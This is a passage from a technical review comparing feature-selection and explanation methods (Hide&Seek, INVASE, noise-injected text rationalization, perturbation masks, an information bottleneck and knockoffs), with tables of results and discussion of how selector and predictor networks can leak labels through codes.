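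Adding 89 columns of noise made the task much harder. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of power and the share of selections that are correct, fell to between 66% and 77% for Hide&Seek in the switch tasks. Averaging ten Hide&Seek models, each trained on 90% of the columns, raised this to between 73% and 79%. INVASE scored higher than either on Syn6, at 84%. On Syn1, though, it scored zero with the penalty chosen by predictive accuracy and 100% with the ideal penalty, which an analyst with real data couldn't have identified.

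### Marginal or conditional draws

When features are correlated, a predictor can sometimes detect a marginal draw. If a surveyor records a flat as 110 m² and the seller records it as 41 m², one of the two figures must be a replacement. If two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a variance of 0.2. Replacing one of them with a marginal draw raises the variance to 2. A predictor that saw only the difference between the two features could guess whether a replacement had taken place and be right about 75% of the time.

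Ellinson and colleagues argue that random draws are much harder to exploit than a fixed value, because the predictor must first learn the joint distribution of the features. They repeated the six tasks with every pair of features equally correlated, at levels from 0 to 0.9. Hide&Seek kept the highest average F1 score, and its switch accuracy never fell below 99.4%. REAL-X's switch accuracy stayed at or above 96.7%. INVASE's ranged from 6% to 84%, though some of that variation is chance because they ran each task only once at each correlation.

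Switch accuracy detects a leak only when the selection omits the switch feature, $X_{11}$. A pair of networks could keep $X_{11}$ in every row and still pass information about the other features through improbable combinations, although Hide&Seek's high F1 scores make that less likely.

They also tried knockoffs from the *Deep Knockoffs* generator as replacement values, to get closer to conditional draws. The results on the independent features were almost the same, except that power on Syn6 fell from 98% to 89%. This comparison couldn't have favoured knockoffs, because when features are independent, a marginal draw is already an exact conditional draw and a learned generator can only add errors. Marginal draws also did better in the version with correlated features.

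Another drawback of using knockoffs as replacement values is that they carry information about the features they replace. In the earlier example of two Gaussian features correlated at 0.8, suppose a selector drops both and replaces them with their knockoffs. Together, the two knockoffs still explain 64% of the variance of the first feature. Draws conditional on the kept features would explain none of it, because the selector kept no features. A knockoff analysis can tolerate this resemblance with some loss of power, but here it leaks information about the dropped features.

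### Credit data

Ellinson and colleagues also tested the method on real features from the records of 30,000 credit-card holders, with labels generated by the same six functions. The features included bills and payments from consecutive months, which are highly correlated, and age served as the switch. The cells again give median power and FDR over 20 runs, in per cent.

| Task | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
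|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 22 |
| Syn2 | 67 / 26 | 100 / 0 | 49 / 13 |
| Syn3 | 100 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 63 / 11 |
| Syn4 | 87 / 34 | 58 / 31 | 63 / 35 |
| Syn5 | 96 / 28 | 80 / 28 | 79 / 41 |
| Syn6 | 87 / 39 | 73 / 31 | 48 / 38 |

INVASE did clearly better on Syn2, finding all the relevant features and no others, while Hide&Seek found 67% of the relevant ones. If the features are numbered in the order the paper lists them, the four relevant ones are bills from four consecutive months. Each bill would then contain most of the same information as the others, so a penalty on the mask would favor keeping fewer of them.

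Hide&Seek nevertheless made the best predictions on that task. It had a 0.885 chance of ranking a random positive row above a random negative one, against 0.863 for INVASE. The selected features may therefore reflect what Hide&Seek's own predictor used but be a poor guide to how the labels arose. In the three switch tasks, Hide&Seek had more power than INVASE, but at least 28% of its selections were false. The two were practically equal at predicting which customers had actually defaulted, at 0.770 and 0.771.

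### The same mix in images

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) applies the same formula to whole images. One network produces a mask with a value for each pixel, and Gaussian noise with the image's mean and standard deviation replaces what the mask removes. A classifier trains on both the masked and the original images.

Formby and colleagues penalize the distance between the distribution of mask values and a target in which most values lie near 0 or 1. They don't penalize the sum of the mask values because a network can reduce that sum by dimming the whole image. Noise largely prevents dimming for a single feature, as the table of mask values shows, but many neighbouring pixels in an image have similar values. If 1,000 pixels share the same Gaussian value and each has a mask value of 0.1, the classifier can average out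 the noise and gain 1.3 nats of information about that value, compared with 0.006 from one pixel.

| Data | Ordinary classifier | Their classifier, original images | Their classifier, masked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 75.5% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 70.2% | 69.8% | 68.0% |
| Lung CT | 72.0% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Brain MRI | 88.2% | 87.1% | 86.0% |
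| Abdominal ultrasound | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |

The accuracy on masked images is high partly because the masks keep much of the image. On ImageNet, the average mask value was about 0.5, although the target distribution has a mean of 0.29. When Formby and colleagues pasted ImageNet objects onto new backgrounds, the classifier correctly classified 60.0% of the masked images, compared with 57.2% for an ordinary classifier, so the masks removed some misleading background.

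The Hide&Seek paper describes the masks as a direct guarantee of what information the classifier receives, but training the mask network and classifier together undermines that guarantee. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, while the noise differs from pixel to pixel, so the classifier can detect the outline of the mask. The mask network receives the whole image and could encode the class in that outline. Accuracy on masked images can't reveal whether this happens. The other main test restores pixels in the order of their mask values and measures the classifier's confidence. It can't reveal this either, because it uses the classifier that was trained with the masks.

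### Zeros, random values and adversarial values

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) compares several replacement values within one method. The network returns a prediction, along with a score for each feature, and keeps the features that score at least 0.5. The row then passes through the network again with the other features replaced. Training rewards keeping few features and leaving the prediction unchanged.

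They tried zeros, random values and adversarial values, which an optimiser chooses to change the prediction as much as possible. On handwritten digits, they also tested each network with the replacement values that the other two had trained on. The last three columns give the share of predictions that stayed the same.

| Replacement in training | Pixels kept | Change in accuracy (points) | Tested with zeros | Tested with random values | Tested with adversarial values |
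|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 23.7% | −1.3 | 96.5% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| Random values | 0.65% | +0.4 | 8.2% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Adversarial values | 1.4% | +0.2 | 11.8% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The random and adversarial values for these images stayed close to the original ones, so the digit remains visible in the pixels left out of the explanation. The adversarial values could differ from the original by at most 0.12, which leaves a white pixel nearly white. Random values seem to give by far the most concise explanations, with about 5 of 784 pixels, but when the omitted pixels were set to zero, only 8% of the predictions stayed the same, which is about what guessing among ten digits would give.

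Another experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, varied the range of the random values. With values within 0.12 of the original, the network kept 9.4% of the pixels and 87.9% of its predictions stayed the same. With values from the whole range, it kept 50.8% of the pixels, but only 16.0% of its predictions stayed the same. With zeros instead of random values, it kept almost the same number of pixels, and 89.8% of its predictions stayed the same.

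Poor results with full-range noise don't necessarily carry over to Hide&Seek. Bassan and colleagues define their random replacement as a draw conditional on the kept features, but in the experiments they drew each pixel uniformly, without regard to the values it normally takes. A corner pixel in a digit image is almost always black, so a draw from that pixel's own column would almost always be black too, whereas a uniform draw is usually some shade of grey.

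## Replacing words with noise while a text explainer is trained

*Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (Storek, Subbiah and McKeown, 2023) puts noise among the features that the selector keeps, whereas Hide&Seek replaces the dropped features with noise. The features are the words of a text, and the selected words serve as the explanation, called a rationale.

The selector is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. This version has about 110 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. The selector gives every word an attention score, and only the 20% of words with the highest scores go to the predictor, a second copy of BERT.

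To get a gradient past this hard selection, Storek and colleagues follow A2R, a design from 2021, and attach an extra predictor directly to the selector. The extra predictor weights all the words by their attention scores, which vary smoothly. Each predictor learns to predict the label and to agree with the other one:

$$L_a = \text{CE}(\hat{Y}_a, Y) + \lambda\,\text{JSD}(\hat{Y}_a, \hat{Y}_r), \qquad L_r = \text{CE}(\hat{Y}_r, Y) + \lambda\,\text{JSD}(\hat{Y}_a, \hat{Y}_r)$$

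Here $\hat{Y}_a$ is the prediction from the attention-weighted words, and $\hat{Y}_r$ is the prediction from the selected words only. CE is the cross-entropy, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two predictions differ. The value of $\lambda$ is 0.1.

### Full stops and commas

Storek and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which researchers gave the selector a label that another classifier had predicted from the full text. The selector learned to pick a full stop for positive texts and a comma for negative ones, and the predictor learned to infer the label from the punctuation mark. Most reviews contain both marks, so the predictor could get the label right without receiving any words that express an opinion. Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training can favour this kind of leak.

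Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, give an example in which the selector did not receive the label. From a review that was positive about a beer's appearance, the selector kept only a full stop, and the prediction was correct. They chose this example by hand, so it doesn't show how common such selections are.

They also trained a selector only to keep about 10% of each text, not to help the predictor. A predictor trained on these fragments got about 95% of them right, while one trained on full texts got about 58% right. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the selector adds false correlations. But the first predictor did much worse on validation texts, so it had probably memorised its training fragments. If the selector's choices had encoded the labels, the predictor would also have done well on new texts. The 58% is hard to interpret too,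 because the second predictor was not trained on fragments.

### The replacement rule

During training, Storek and colleagues replace some of the selected words with random words from the vocabulary before the predictor receives them. The chance of replacement depends on a word's TF-IDF score, which is high if the word is frequent in this text but appears in few others. For a text of $n$ words with scores $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the chance of replacing word $i$ is

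$$\frac{w_{\max} - w_i}{\sum_{j}(w_{\max} - w_j)}\; p\,n$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the highest score in the text and $p$ is the noise level. The chances average $p$ over the whole text, and the highest-scoring word is never replaced. With invented scores and a noise level of 0.2, the five-token review "The film is superb." gives:

| Token | TF-IDF | Chance of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.0 | 27% |
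| film | 0.2 | 22% |
| is | 0.1 | 24% |
| superb | 1.0 | 0% |
| full stop | 0.0 | 27% |

The random word is drawn using a similar formula that makes words with a high average TF-IDF less likely, so that the noise rarely inserts a word that suggests a label. Testing uses the selected words without noise.

### How noise could disrupt a code

Suppose the predictor has by chance come to treat a full stop as slightly positive. The selector can then lower the loss by keeping full stops in positive reviews, which strengthens the association and lets the code develop. Storek and colleagues argue that noise interrupts this process. The noise can replace the full stop with a random word, but it leaves a word like "superb" intact. The predictor doesn't respond to the random word as it would to the full stop, so keeping full stops does less to lower the loss.

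Replacing words with noise can slow the formation of a code, but training still rewards one. In a 200-word review whose average TF-IDF score is a fifth of the highest, a full stop with a score of zero has a 25% chance of being replaced at a noise level of 0.2. If the selector keeps ten full stops among its 40 words, the chance of losing all ten is about one in a million. Two networks that have already learned the code can therefore repeat it often enough for it to survive the noise.

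The noise also changes words without moving them. Storek and colleagues define the predictor's input so that a dropped word leaves a blank in its place. The explainer and predictor could therefore encode the label in the positions of the selected words, for instance if the explainer keeps words near the start of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones.

Their explanation also fits the general game between selector and predictor better than it fits their own model. In their model, the selector learns from the extra predictor, which receives no noise. The noise reaches the selector only through the agreement term, which has a weight of 0.1.

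That extra predictor may explain why a trainable BERT can select poorly. BERT represents each word in context, so its representation of a full stop can summarise the whole review. The extra predictor can then do well no matter which words get high attention scores, but the main predictor receives only the words themselves. Noise would make the two predictors disagree more whenever the selector favours common words, which would push the selector towards rarer ones. The experiments don't test either explanation directly, because they measure agreement with human marks rather than whether there is a code.

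### Agreement with human marks

Earlier work mostly used beer reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, which later asked for the data to be withdrawn. Storek and colleagues built a replacement from film reviews, with 40,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. Only the test reviews have human markings of the words that justify the label.

They also used three existing data sets from the ERASER collection. One contains film reviews. In MultiRC, the model predicts whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct, and in FEVER, whether a text supports or refutes a claim. For these two, the selector keeps whole sentences. The table gives means over five random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets. Agreement is the F1 score between the selected words or sentences and those that people marked.

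| Data | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Agreement without noise | Agreement with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New film benchmark | 82.4 (8.6) | 87.9 (1.8) | 27.6 (3.0) | 33.3 (0.8) |
| Same, selector's BERT frozen | 85.0 (0.8) | 85.8 (1.1) | 30.0 (0.5) | 30.5 (0.6) |
| ERASER film reviews | 84.0 (2.9) | 85.7 (2.7) | 36.4 (2.8) | 38.6 (0.6) |
| MultiRC | 66.1 (1.9) | 66.4 (0.8) | 19.3 (1.8) | 23.8 (1.4) |
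| FEVER | 82.1 (3.2) | 78.2 (1.9) | 36.7 (0.5) | 39.5 (2.5) |

Adding noise raised agreement in every row. Storek and colleagues report p-values below 0.01 for the new benchmark and MultiRC, below 0.05 for FEVER, and below 0.1 for the ERASER film reviews. On the new benchmark, a trainable selector had the lowest agreement without noise and the highest with it, while a frozen selector gained little.

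The changes in accuracy are less consistent. The gain of 5.5 points on the new benchmark has a standard error of about 3.9, because accuracy without noise varied widely between seeds. Four runs at 86% and one at 67% would produce the published mean and spread, so the noise may mainly have prevented an occasional failed run. The fall of 3.9 points on FEVER has a standard error of about 1.7, so it is less likely to be due to chance than the gain on films.

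With noise, the selector's agreement score was 33.3. People had marked 24.4% of the words it kept, and it found 52.7% of the words they had marked. Since the selector always keeps 20% of the text, people must have marked roughly 9%. A random 20% would then score about 13, and a 20% selection that included every marked word would score about 63. The marks are also inconsistent, since some reviews have only short phrases marked and others have several sentences in a row.

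Storek and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen reviews and found that the explainer trained with noise tended to select longer unbroken passages, while the baseline often selected single words. This makes the explanations easier to read. In one example, though, the longer passage also included an irrelevant part of the previous sentence.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Agreement with human marks measures plausibility. For faithfulness, Storek and colleagues use two scores based on $P$, the probability that the model gives to a class:

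$$\text{comprehensiveness} = P(\text{full text}) - P(\text{text without the selected words})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P(\text{full text}) - P(\text{selected words only})$$

High comprehensiveness means that removing the selected words lowers the probability a lot. Low sufficiency means that the selected words alone support the prediction about as well as the full text, or better.

| Data | Comprehensiveness, without → with noise | Sufficiency, without → with noise |
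|---|---|---|
| New film benchmark | 0.03 → 0.04 | −0.03 → −0.04 |
| ERASER film reviews | 0.02 → 0.05 | −0.04 → −0.02 |
| MultiRC | −0.01 → −0.01 | −0.02 → −0.02 |
| FEVER | 0.02 → 0.02 | −0.01 → 0.00 |

Most of these changes are no larger than the spread between seeds. The largest, a gain in comprehensiveness on the ERASER film reviews, comes with a worse sufficiency score on the same data. The noise therefore improved plausibility much more clearly than it improved measured faithfulness.

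The negative sufficiency scores mean that the model was slightly more confident with the selected words than with the full text, which is unsurprising because the main predictor was trained only on selected words. The low comprehensiveness scores mean that the other 80% of the text supported nearly the same prediction, perhaps because film reviews tend to repeat their verdict. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) criticises both scores for removing or keeping words entirely, regardless of how important each one is.

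Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can't be used to detect a code. For example, a predictor that has learned the punctuation code might give a positive review a 50% chance of being positive when both marks are present, 99% when given only the full stops, and 1% when the full stops are missing. If the selector keeps the full stops, comprehensiveness is 0.49 and sufficiency is −0.49, both far better than any score in the table.

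### Choosing the noise level

Agreement was best at a noise level of 0.05 on FEVER, 0.1 on the ERASER film reviews, 0.2 on the new benchmark and 0.3 on MultiRC. On every data set, agreement fell once the noise became too strong, because the noise destroyed useful words as well as useless ones. Storek and colleagues suggest that the best level may depend on the task, on whether people marked words or sentences, and on other training settings, but leave this for later work.

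These optima come from test texts with human marks. The method is meant for people who have no marked texts, and they can't compute the optima. Predictive accuracy is a poor substitute, because noise lowered it on FEVER while raising agreement. An analyst could mark a few hundred texts by hand and tune the noise on those, but would lose part of the advantage of learning without marks.

Storek and colleagues acknowledge that the noise can also make training less predictable. With a trainable selector, the spread in agreement shrank on the two film data sets but rose from 0.5 to 2.5 on FEVER.

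### Common words that matter

The replacement rule assumes that words with low TF-IDF scores are unimportant. In one review, people had marked the passage "the film is cast perfectly", but the selector trained with noise left out "film". Storek and colleagues concede that their model learns to ignore common words even in the minority of cases where those words matter. They suggest replacing TF-IDF with a rule designed for the task, but do not test one.

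Leaving out "film" does little harm, since "cast perfectly" makes the verdict clear. Losing a word like "not" would do more harm. It appears in a large share of reviews, so its TF-IDF score is low and the noise will often replace it, turning "not funny" into a random word followed by "funny". The predictor then learns from negative reviews in which the only remaining evidence is positive.

The assumption also complicates the main result. People who mark the reasons for a verdict probably favour distinctive words over common ones, so a rule that favours rare words could raise agreement with them even if there had been no code. Replacing words at the same rate but regardless of TF-IDF would help to separate the two effects, but the experiments vary only the noise level. The selector gained just 0.5 points from the same rule when its BERT weights were frozen, which suggests that the preference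 for rare words isn't the whole explanation, although a frozen selector is also less free to adopt that preference.

The rule also depends on the language. TF-IDF counts each form of a word separately, which works for English. Storek and colleagues expect that in a language such as Czech, where words take many forms, TF-IDF would need to count the forms of a word together.

### Later tests and two alternatives

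Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, retested noise injection on beer and hotel reviews. Each task concerns one aspect, such as a beer's aroma, although the review covers several. The table shows agreement with human marks when the selector keeps about 10% of the text. Values are again means over five seeds, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column gives the results for their own method.

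| Aspect | Plain selector and predictor | With noise injection | Largest change on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 60.0 (1.2) | 59.2 (1.8) | 65.7 (1.1) |
| Beer, aroma | 43.5 (21.7) | 57.2 (4.4) | 68.1 (1.9) |
| Beer, palate | 52.4 (1.2) | 23.1 (18.6) | 63.5 (1.9) |
| Hotel, location | 51.4 (1.0) | 50.8 (1.0) | 54.4 (1.6) |
| Hotel, service | 43.1 (0.5) | 43.3 (1.4) | 46.3 (1.5) |
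| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 (0.4) | 37.6 (0.6) | 36.6 (0.5) |

Noise appears to have kept some runs from failing on aroma but made others fail on palate. When selections of 20% and 30% are included, noise raised average agreement in 11 of 18 comparisons, sometimes by very little. In the 2025 experiments by Liu and colleagues, which used a single seed, it raised agreement in 7 of 12. On palate, it lowered agreement in every comparison in both papers.

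These tests used small recurrent networks instead of BERT. The mixed results are consistent with Storek and colleagues' finding that a selector with more trainable capacity benefits more from noise, but they also show that the benefit depends on the model and the data. In the beer reviews, praise for the taste also predicts the rating for appearance, because a beer that tastes good often looks good as well. The noise doesn't address this problem, because words of praise tend to be distinctive and so are rarely replaced.

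The 2025 paper proposes using a third network, the attacker, to find codes. The attacker selects words from each text to make the predictor give the wrong label. For example, if the predictor treats full stops as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select full stops from negative reviews. The predictor then trains to answer 50% on whatever the attacker selects, which weakens the code. Adding this method to the plain selector and predictor raised agreement in all 12 comparisons, and it beat noise injection in nine.

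The attacker can also pick out genuine praise in a negative review, and training the predictor to answer 50% on that praise can weaken its response to real evidence. Liu and colleagues show that the damage is limited if a phrase of praise appears at least as often in positive reviews as in negative ones. In the worst case, the predictor is trained on the phrase equally often with a target of 100%, from the selector, and a target of 50%, from the attacker. It then outputs 75%, which is still a positive prediction.

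For the same reason, a successful attack doesn't prove that a code exists. The attacker fooled the plain predictor very often, but some of those successes may have come from real praise or criticism. After the extra training, the attacker succeeded about half the time.

The 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues drops the goal of predicting well from the selected words. Its selector looks for the words whose removal changes the prediction most:

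$$\max_{Z}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid X_{-Z})\big)$$

where $X$ is the full text and $X_{-Z}$ the text without the selected words $Z$. Removing words that are null as a group leaves the prediction unchanged, so this objective gives no credit for selecting praise of a beer's taste if the comments on its appearance already determine the label. It also gives the selector no reason to form a code. Any hint about the label in the remaining text would help the predictor, and so make the removal *less* damaging.

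This method had higher average agreement than noise injection in 17 of the 18 comparisons. However, its predictor trains on the full text and on the text without the selected words, never on the selected words alone. It therefore drops the requirement, which Storek and colleagues keep, that the predictor receive only the words in the explanation.

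## Adding noise while a mask is fitted to a fixed network

A selector and a predictor can develop a code because both networks learn. This cannot happen when an analyst fits only a mask to a fixed network, usually for one input at a time. But the network already responds to many patterns unrelated to what an image shows, and an optimiser that adjusts thousands of mask values can exploit them.

### How a mask finds artefacts

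Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, fitted masks to image classifiers. In what they call the deletion game, the optimiser looks for the smallest region whose removal stops the network from recognising an object:

$$\min_m\; \lambda \sum_u (1 - m_u) + f_c\big(\Phi(x, m)\big)$$

Here $m_u$ is 1 if pixel $u$ is kept and 0 if it is removed, $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$, and $\Phi(x, m)$ is the image after replacement. Fong and Vedaldi tried three replacements: an average colour, Gaussian noise and a blurred copy of the image. The goal of the opposite task, the preservation game, is to find the smallest region that keeps the probability high.

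This objective alone gave poor explanations. In two images, the fitted mask changed the prediction without removing the object. In one, it added swirls along the rim of a cup. In the other, where the object was a pole, it put sharp marks in the sky.

An invented network shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has 50,000 pixels, all of them 0.5 brighter than the average colour. The network gives each pixel a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, alternating from one column to the next, so the contributions cancel. For other reasons, the network gives the class a probability of 90%, or log-odds of 2.2. A mask that moves only the positively weighted pixels 5% of the way towards the average colour lowers the log-odds by 25,000 × 0.01 × 0.025 = 6.25, and the probability falls to 2%. This mask incurs the same penalty as one that removes 1,250 pixels, or 2.5% of the image, but a person would hardly see the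 change.

Filling with noise instead of a constant doesn't help here. Each affected pixel receives only 5% noise, and at such small weights the noise almost averages out across 25,000 pixels, while the shift towards the average colour remains.

### Blur, random shifts and coarse masks

Fong and Vedaldi used blur for most of their explanations. They found that constant colours and noise produced artefacts more easily, because both create sharp contrasts. In the invented example, blurring an evenly bright image changes nothing, so the mask has no effect.

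According to *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022), a slight blur creates almost no artefacts but removes very little information, while a stronger blur removes more information but is more likely to create artefacts.

Fong and Vedaldi added two further safeguards. One randomly shifts the image by up to three pixels relative to the mask and minimises the average class probability over the shifts. A mask that works only in one exact position then loses much of its effect. In the example, shifting by one column makes the mask dim the negatively weighted pixels, which raises the log-odds by 6.25. The average probability over the shifts is 51% instead of 2%, so the artefact is much weaker but not quite gone.

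The other safeguard restricts the mask. The optimiser adjusts a 28 by 28 grid of values, which the method enlarges eightfold and blurs, so the optimiser can't treat neighbouring columns of pixels differently. A total-variation penalty also sums the cubed differences between neighbouring mask values. An edge that goes from 0 to 1 in one step adds 1 to this sum, while an edge spread evenly over ten steps adds only 0.01.

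Covert and colleagues say these measures guard against adversarial solutions and are key to the method's visually compelling results. The explanation therefore depends on them as well as on the network. Fong and Vedaldi report that the method failed to highlight very small objects, because the penalties favour masks suited to objects that are easy to see.

To test whether the masks depended on the kind of replacement, they simplified masks fitted with blur into plain shapes and applied them to 5,000 images with all three replacements. The class probability fell quickly each time, which suggests the masks marked regions the network relied on and didn't just exploit a peculiar reaction to blur. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon affected the network's prediction more.

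### What averaging over noise does to the objective

Random shifts turn the objective into an average, and so does adding random numbers to the input at every step. If $J$ is the original objective and $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, the optimiser works on

$$J_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[J(x + \sigma\epsilon)\big], \qquad \nabla J_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla J(x + \sigma\epsilon)\big]$$

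This is a smoothed version of $J$, whose value at each point is the average of $J$ around that point. Smoothing multiplies a wave $\sin(\omega x)$ by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$, so it hardly affects slow changes but removes fast ones.

Take the function

$$f(x) = x + 0.05\sin(50x)$$

The function $x + 0.05\sin(50x)$ looks like a straight line with a slight ripple that never moves it more than 0.05 from the line. But its slope is $1 + 2.5\cos(50x)$, which runs from −1.5 to 3.5 and is negative at 37% of points. An optimiser that minimises the function between 0 and 1 in small steps, starting at $x = 1$, stops at $x = 0.966$, where the output is still 0.92. The output at $x = 0$ is 0.

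| Standard deviation of the noise | Share of the ripple that remains | Range of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −1.5 to 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 88% | −1.2 to 3.2 |
| 0.03 | 32% | 0.19 to 1.81 |
| 0.05 | 4.4% | 0.89 to 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004% | 0.99999 to 1.00001 |

When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope is almost exactly 1 everywhere. The optimiser can follow it down to 0 because the gradient now reflects the overall trend instead of the nearest bump. In practice, the optimiser averages a limited number of draws. With ten draws per step, the estimated slope still has a standard deviation of about 0.56, so it has the wrong sign about 4% of the time.

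The smoothing also removes any dependence on the ripple from the explanation, even when the analyst wants to know about it. It removes effects that vary quickly, however large they are. Suppose a second feature enters the model as $\sin(50x_2)$, without the factor of 0.05. Changing this feature can move the output by 2, which is more than moving the first feature between 0 and 1 can. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 scrambles the sine so thoroughly that the true value of $x_2$ no longer makes a difference, and the feature gets an importance of zero.

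An explanation fitted with noise is faithful to a smoothed version of the network. If the network runs on clean inputs, its sensitivity to fine patterns is part of its behavior, and an analyst looking for this kind of weakness should use less noise.

### An information bottleneck for attribution

Schulz and colleagues put the noise inside the network, using the mixture of activations and random draws mentioned in connection with Hide&Seek. They insert it after one layer of a trained image classifier. If $R$ is an activation in that layer, the later layers receive

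$$Z = \lambda R + (1 - \lambda)\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_R, \sigma_R^2)$$

where $\lambda$ is the mask value, and $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R^2$ are the activation's mean and variance over many images. The optimiser minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Z \mid R)\,\|\,Q(Z)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the cross-entropy for the target class. The second, the upper bound on information mentioned earlier, measures how far the distribution of the mixed activation, given the real one, is from pure noise $Q(Z) = \mathcal{N}(\mu_R, \sigma_R^2)$. If the real activation lies $r$ standard deviations from its mean, the divergence is

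$$-\ln(1 - \lambda) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - \lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 r^2 - 1\big]$$

With a half-open mask, an activation adds 0.32 nats to the penalty if it equals its mean and 1.44 nats if it lies three standard deviations away. Keeping an unusual activation therefore increases the penalty more than keeping an ordinary one.

To explain one image, Schulz and colleagues start with every mask value at 0.993, so that almost everything passes. They then take ten steps with the Adam optimiser, each using ten copies of the image with different noise, for a total of 100 runs of the network. To make the heatmap, they add up the divergence over all the channels at each position, convert it to bits and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

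The noise smooths more as the mask closes. At the mask's starting value, the noise is only 0.7% of an activation's standard deviation. If a later layer had the ripple from the example and the activation had a standard deviation of 1, this noise would leave 95% of the ripple. At a mask value of 0.9, the noise would remove almost all of it.

Pooling layers, and filters that move several pixels at a time, skip parts of their input, and the mask overfitted to the resulting grid despite the noise. Schulz and colleagues therefore blur the mask during optimisation. This differs from blurring only the finished heatmap because it also averages the gradients of neighbouring positions.

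They also trained a second network, the readout network, to predict the mask from the classifier's activations. It needs the correct labels in training but not when it explains a new image. The next table shows how the trade-off weight $\beta$ affected ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers. Without a mask, ResNet-50 classifies 76.0% of the images correctly. In the table, $k$ is the number of activations in the layer, so a weight of $10/k$ means ten times the average penalty per activation.

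| Weight $\beta$ | Penalty per activation, fitted mask | Accuracy, fitted mask | Accuracy, readout network |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1/k$ | 0.525 | 96.3% | 75.6% |
| $1/k$ | 0.248 | 100% | 73.5% |
| $10/k$ | 0.098 | 98.4% | 66.0% |
| $100/k$ | 0.019 | 42.7% | 30.2% |

Removing information raised the accuracy from 76% to as much as 100%. The optimiser is given the correct label and removes evidence for other classes, as in the explanations for a chosen class that Jethani and colleagues studied. A high class probability after masking therefore doesn't show that the mask kept everything the network had used.

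One test used in the comparison with other methods measured the share of the highest-scoring pixels that fell inside a box people had drawn around the object. Another, the degradation test, replaced image tiles in order of importance and in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves of class probability. A higher score is better in both tests.

| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
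|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted mask, $\beta = 10/k$ | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| Readout network | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.541 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.502 | 0.455 | 0.439 | 0.399 |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The fitted mask does clearly better in the box test, but this test measures agreement with people more than faithfulness. In the degradation test, the mask is practically level with Guided Grad-CAM. (Grad-CAM weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their gradients, and the guided version combines the result with a more detailed map.) Schulz and colleagues tuned their own settings on the degradation score but ran the other methods with the settings their inventors recommended, so a small lead on that test means little.

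They guarantee that the network doesn't need regions with a score of zero to classify the image correctly, but add that it may still use them when there is no noise. If an image contains two dogs, for instance, the mask may keep one and discard the other. An activation in the middle of a network also depends on the pixels around its position, so the pixels directly beneath a zero on the heatmap may still matter.

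### Filling the mask with knockoffs

Knockoffs can also serve as replacement values in mask fitting. Conditional replacement can hide the importance of pixels that are predictable from their neighbours. In *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021) wanted to correct this weakness. They expected knockoffs to hide the importance of fewer pixels, because a knockoff should resemble its original as little as possible.

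They explained a classifier of handwritten digits on 2,966 images that it had classified correctly. An optimiser adjusted the probability of replacing each pixel, using eight random masks per step. The fillings were zeros, values from a generative model given the remaining pixels, and pixels of a knockoff image. To score a mask, Popescu and colleagues drew the smallest box around the marked pixels, enlarged its contents to full size and calculated

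$$\ln \max(\text{share of the image in the box},\, 0.05) - \ln p(\text{class} \mid \text{enlarged box})$$

A lower score means a smaller box is enough for the classifier. The results for the smallest region that supports the prediction depend on the cut-off for counting a pixel as marked.

| Filling | Cut-off 0.4 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −0.266 | −0.228 | −0.154 |
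| Generative model | −0.440 | −0.334 | −0.167 |
| Knockoff | −0.418 | −0.391 | −0.363 |

At the middle cut-off, knockoffs did better than the generative model. The difference was about the same as the advantage of a box covering 68% of the image over one covering 72%, if the classifier is equally certain of both.

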